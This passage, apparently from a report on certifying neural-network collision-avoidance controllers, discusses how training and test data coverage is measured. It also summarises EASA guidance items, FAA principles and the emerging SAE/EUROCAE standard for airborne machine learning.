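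In Stefani and colleagues' data, about 90% of the bins for relative altitude had at least one encounter, but D was 1.04. Most encounters were within 500 feet of the ownship's altitude, while the target was much more spread out. The same data was "good" by a second measure, Cramér's V, partly because it penalises empty bins less. They chose the targets by expert judgement and acknowledge that the altitude target may be too broad.

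Filling the bins of each variable separately leaves most combinations untested. The horizontal system has four variables with 100 bins each and one with 20, which makes two billion combinations. At most, 1.97 million rows can fill 0.1% of them.

According to Stefani and colleagues, the 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses data coverage in four places:

- DA-04: specify the required data quality, including completeness and representativeness, and document where the data comes from
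- DM-07-2: check that the data follows the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for example with a statistical test
- DM-08: confirm that the test data covers the whole operational design domain
- LM-16: cover the combinations of parameters, taken two at a time

The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness. The statistical test it suggests also helped little here, because with so many rows it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly.

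None of these four items requires a proof about trajectories. A controller trained and tested on excellent data may still cause a collision, and a closed-loop proof does not depend on the quality of the training data. The data requirements are still useful for judging a proof, because they require evidence about which conditions occur in service.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Established aviation standards require developers to derive precise requirements for each component and then show that the component meets them. Clavière and colleagues argue that this does not work for a neural network, because its intended behaviour is usually given only by examples. They propose proving safety for the whole system instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration also states, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation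 design assurance".

In Europe, the new rules were still at the proposal stage in the autumn of 2026. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. They were published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) describes its approach as human-centred and risk-based, and lists NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance.

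The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) published principles include taking an incremental approach, using industry standards and distinguishing "learned" AI from "learning" AI. The distinction matters for verification because a proof about fixed weights no longer applies if the controller keeps learning in service. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies on any subject.

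An industry standard could eventually give developers more specific instructions. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were preparing joint guidelines, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning, and aimed to publish them in June 2026. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different, so a developer may have to present the evidence for the same controller in two ways.
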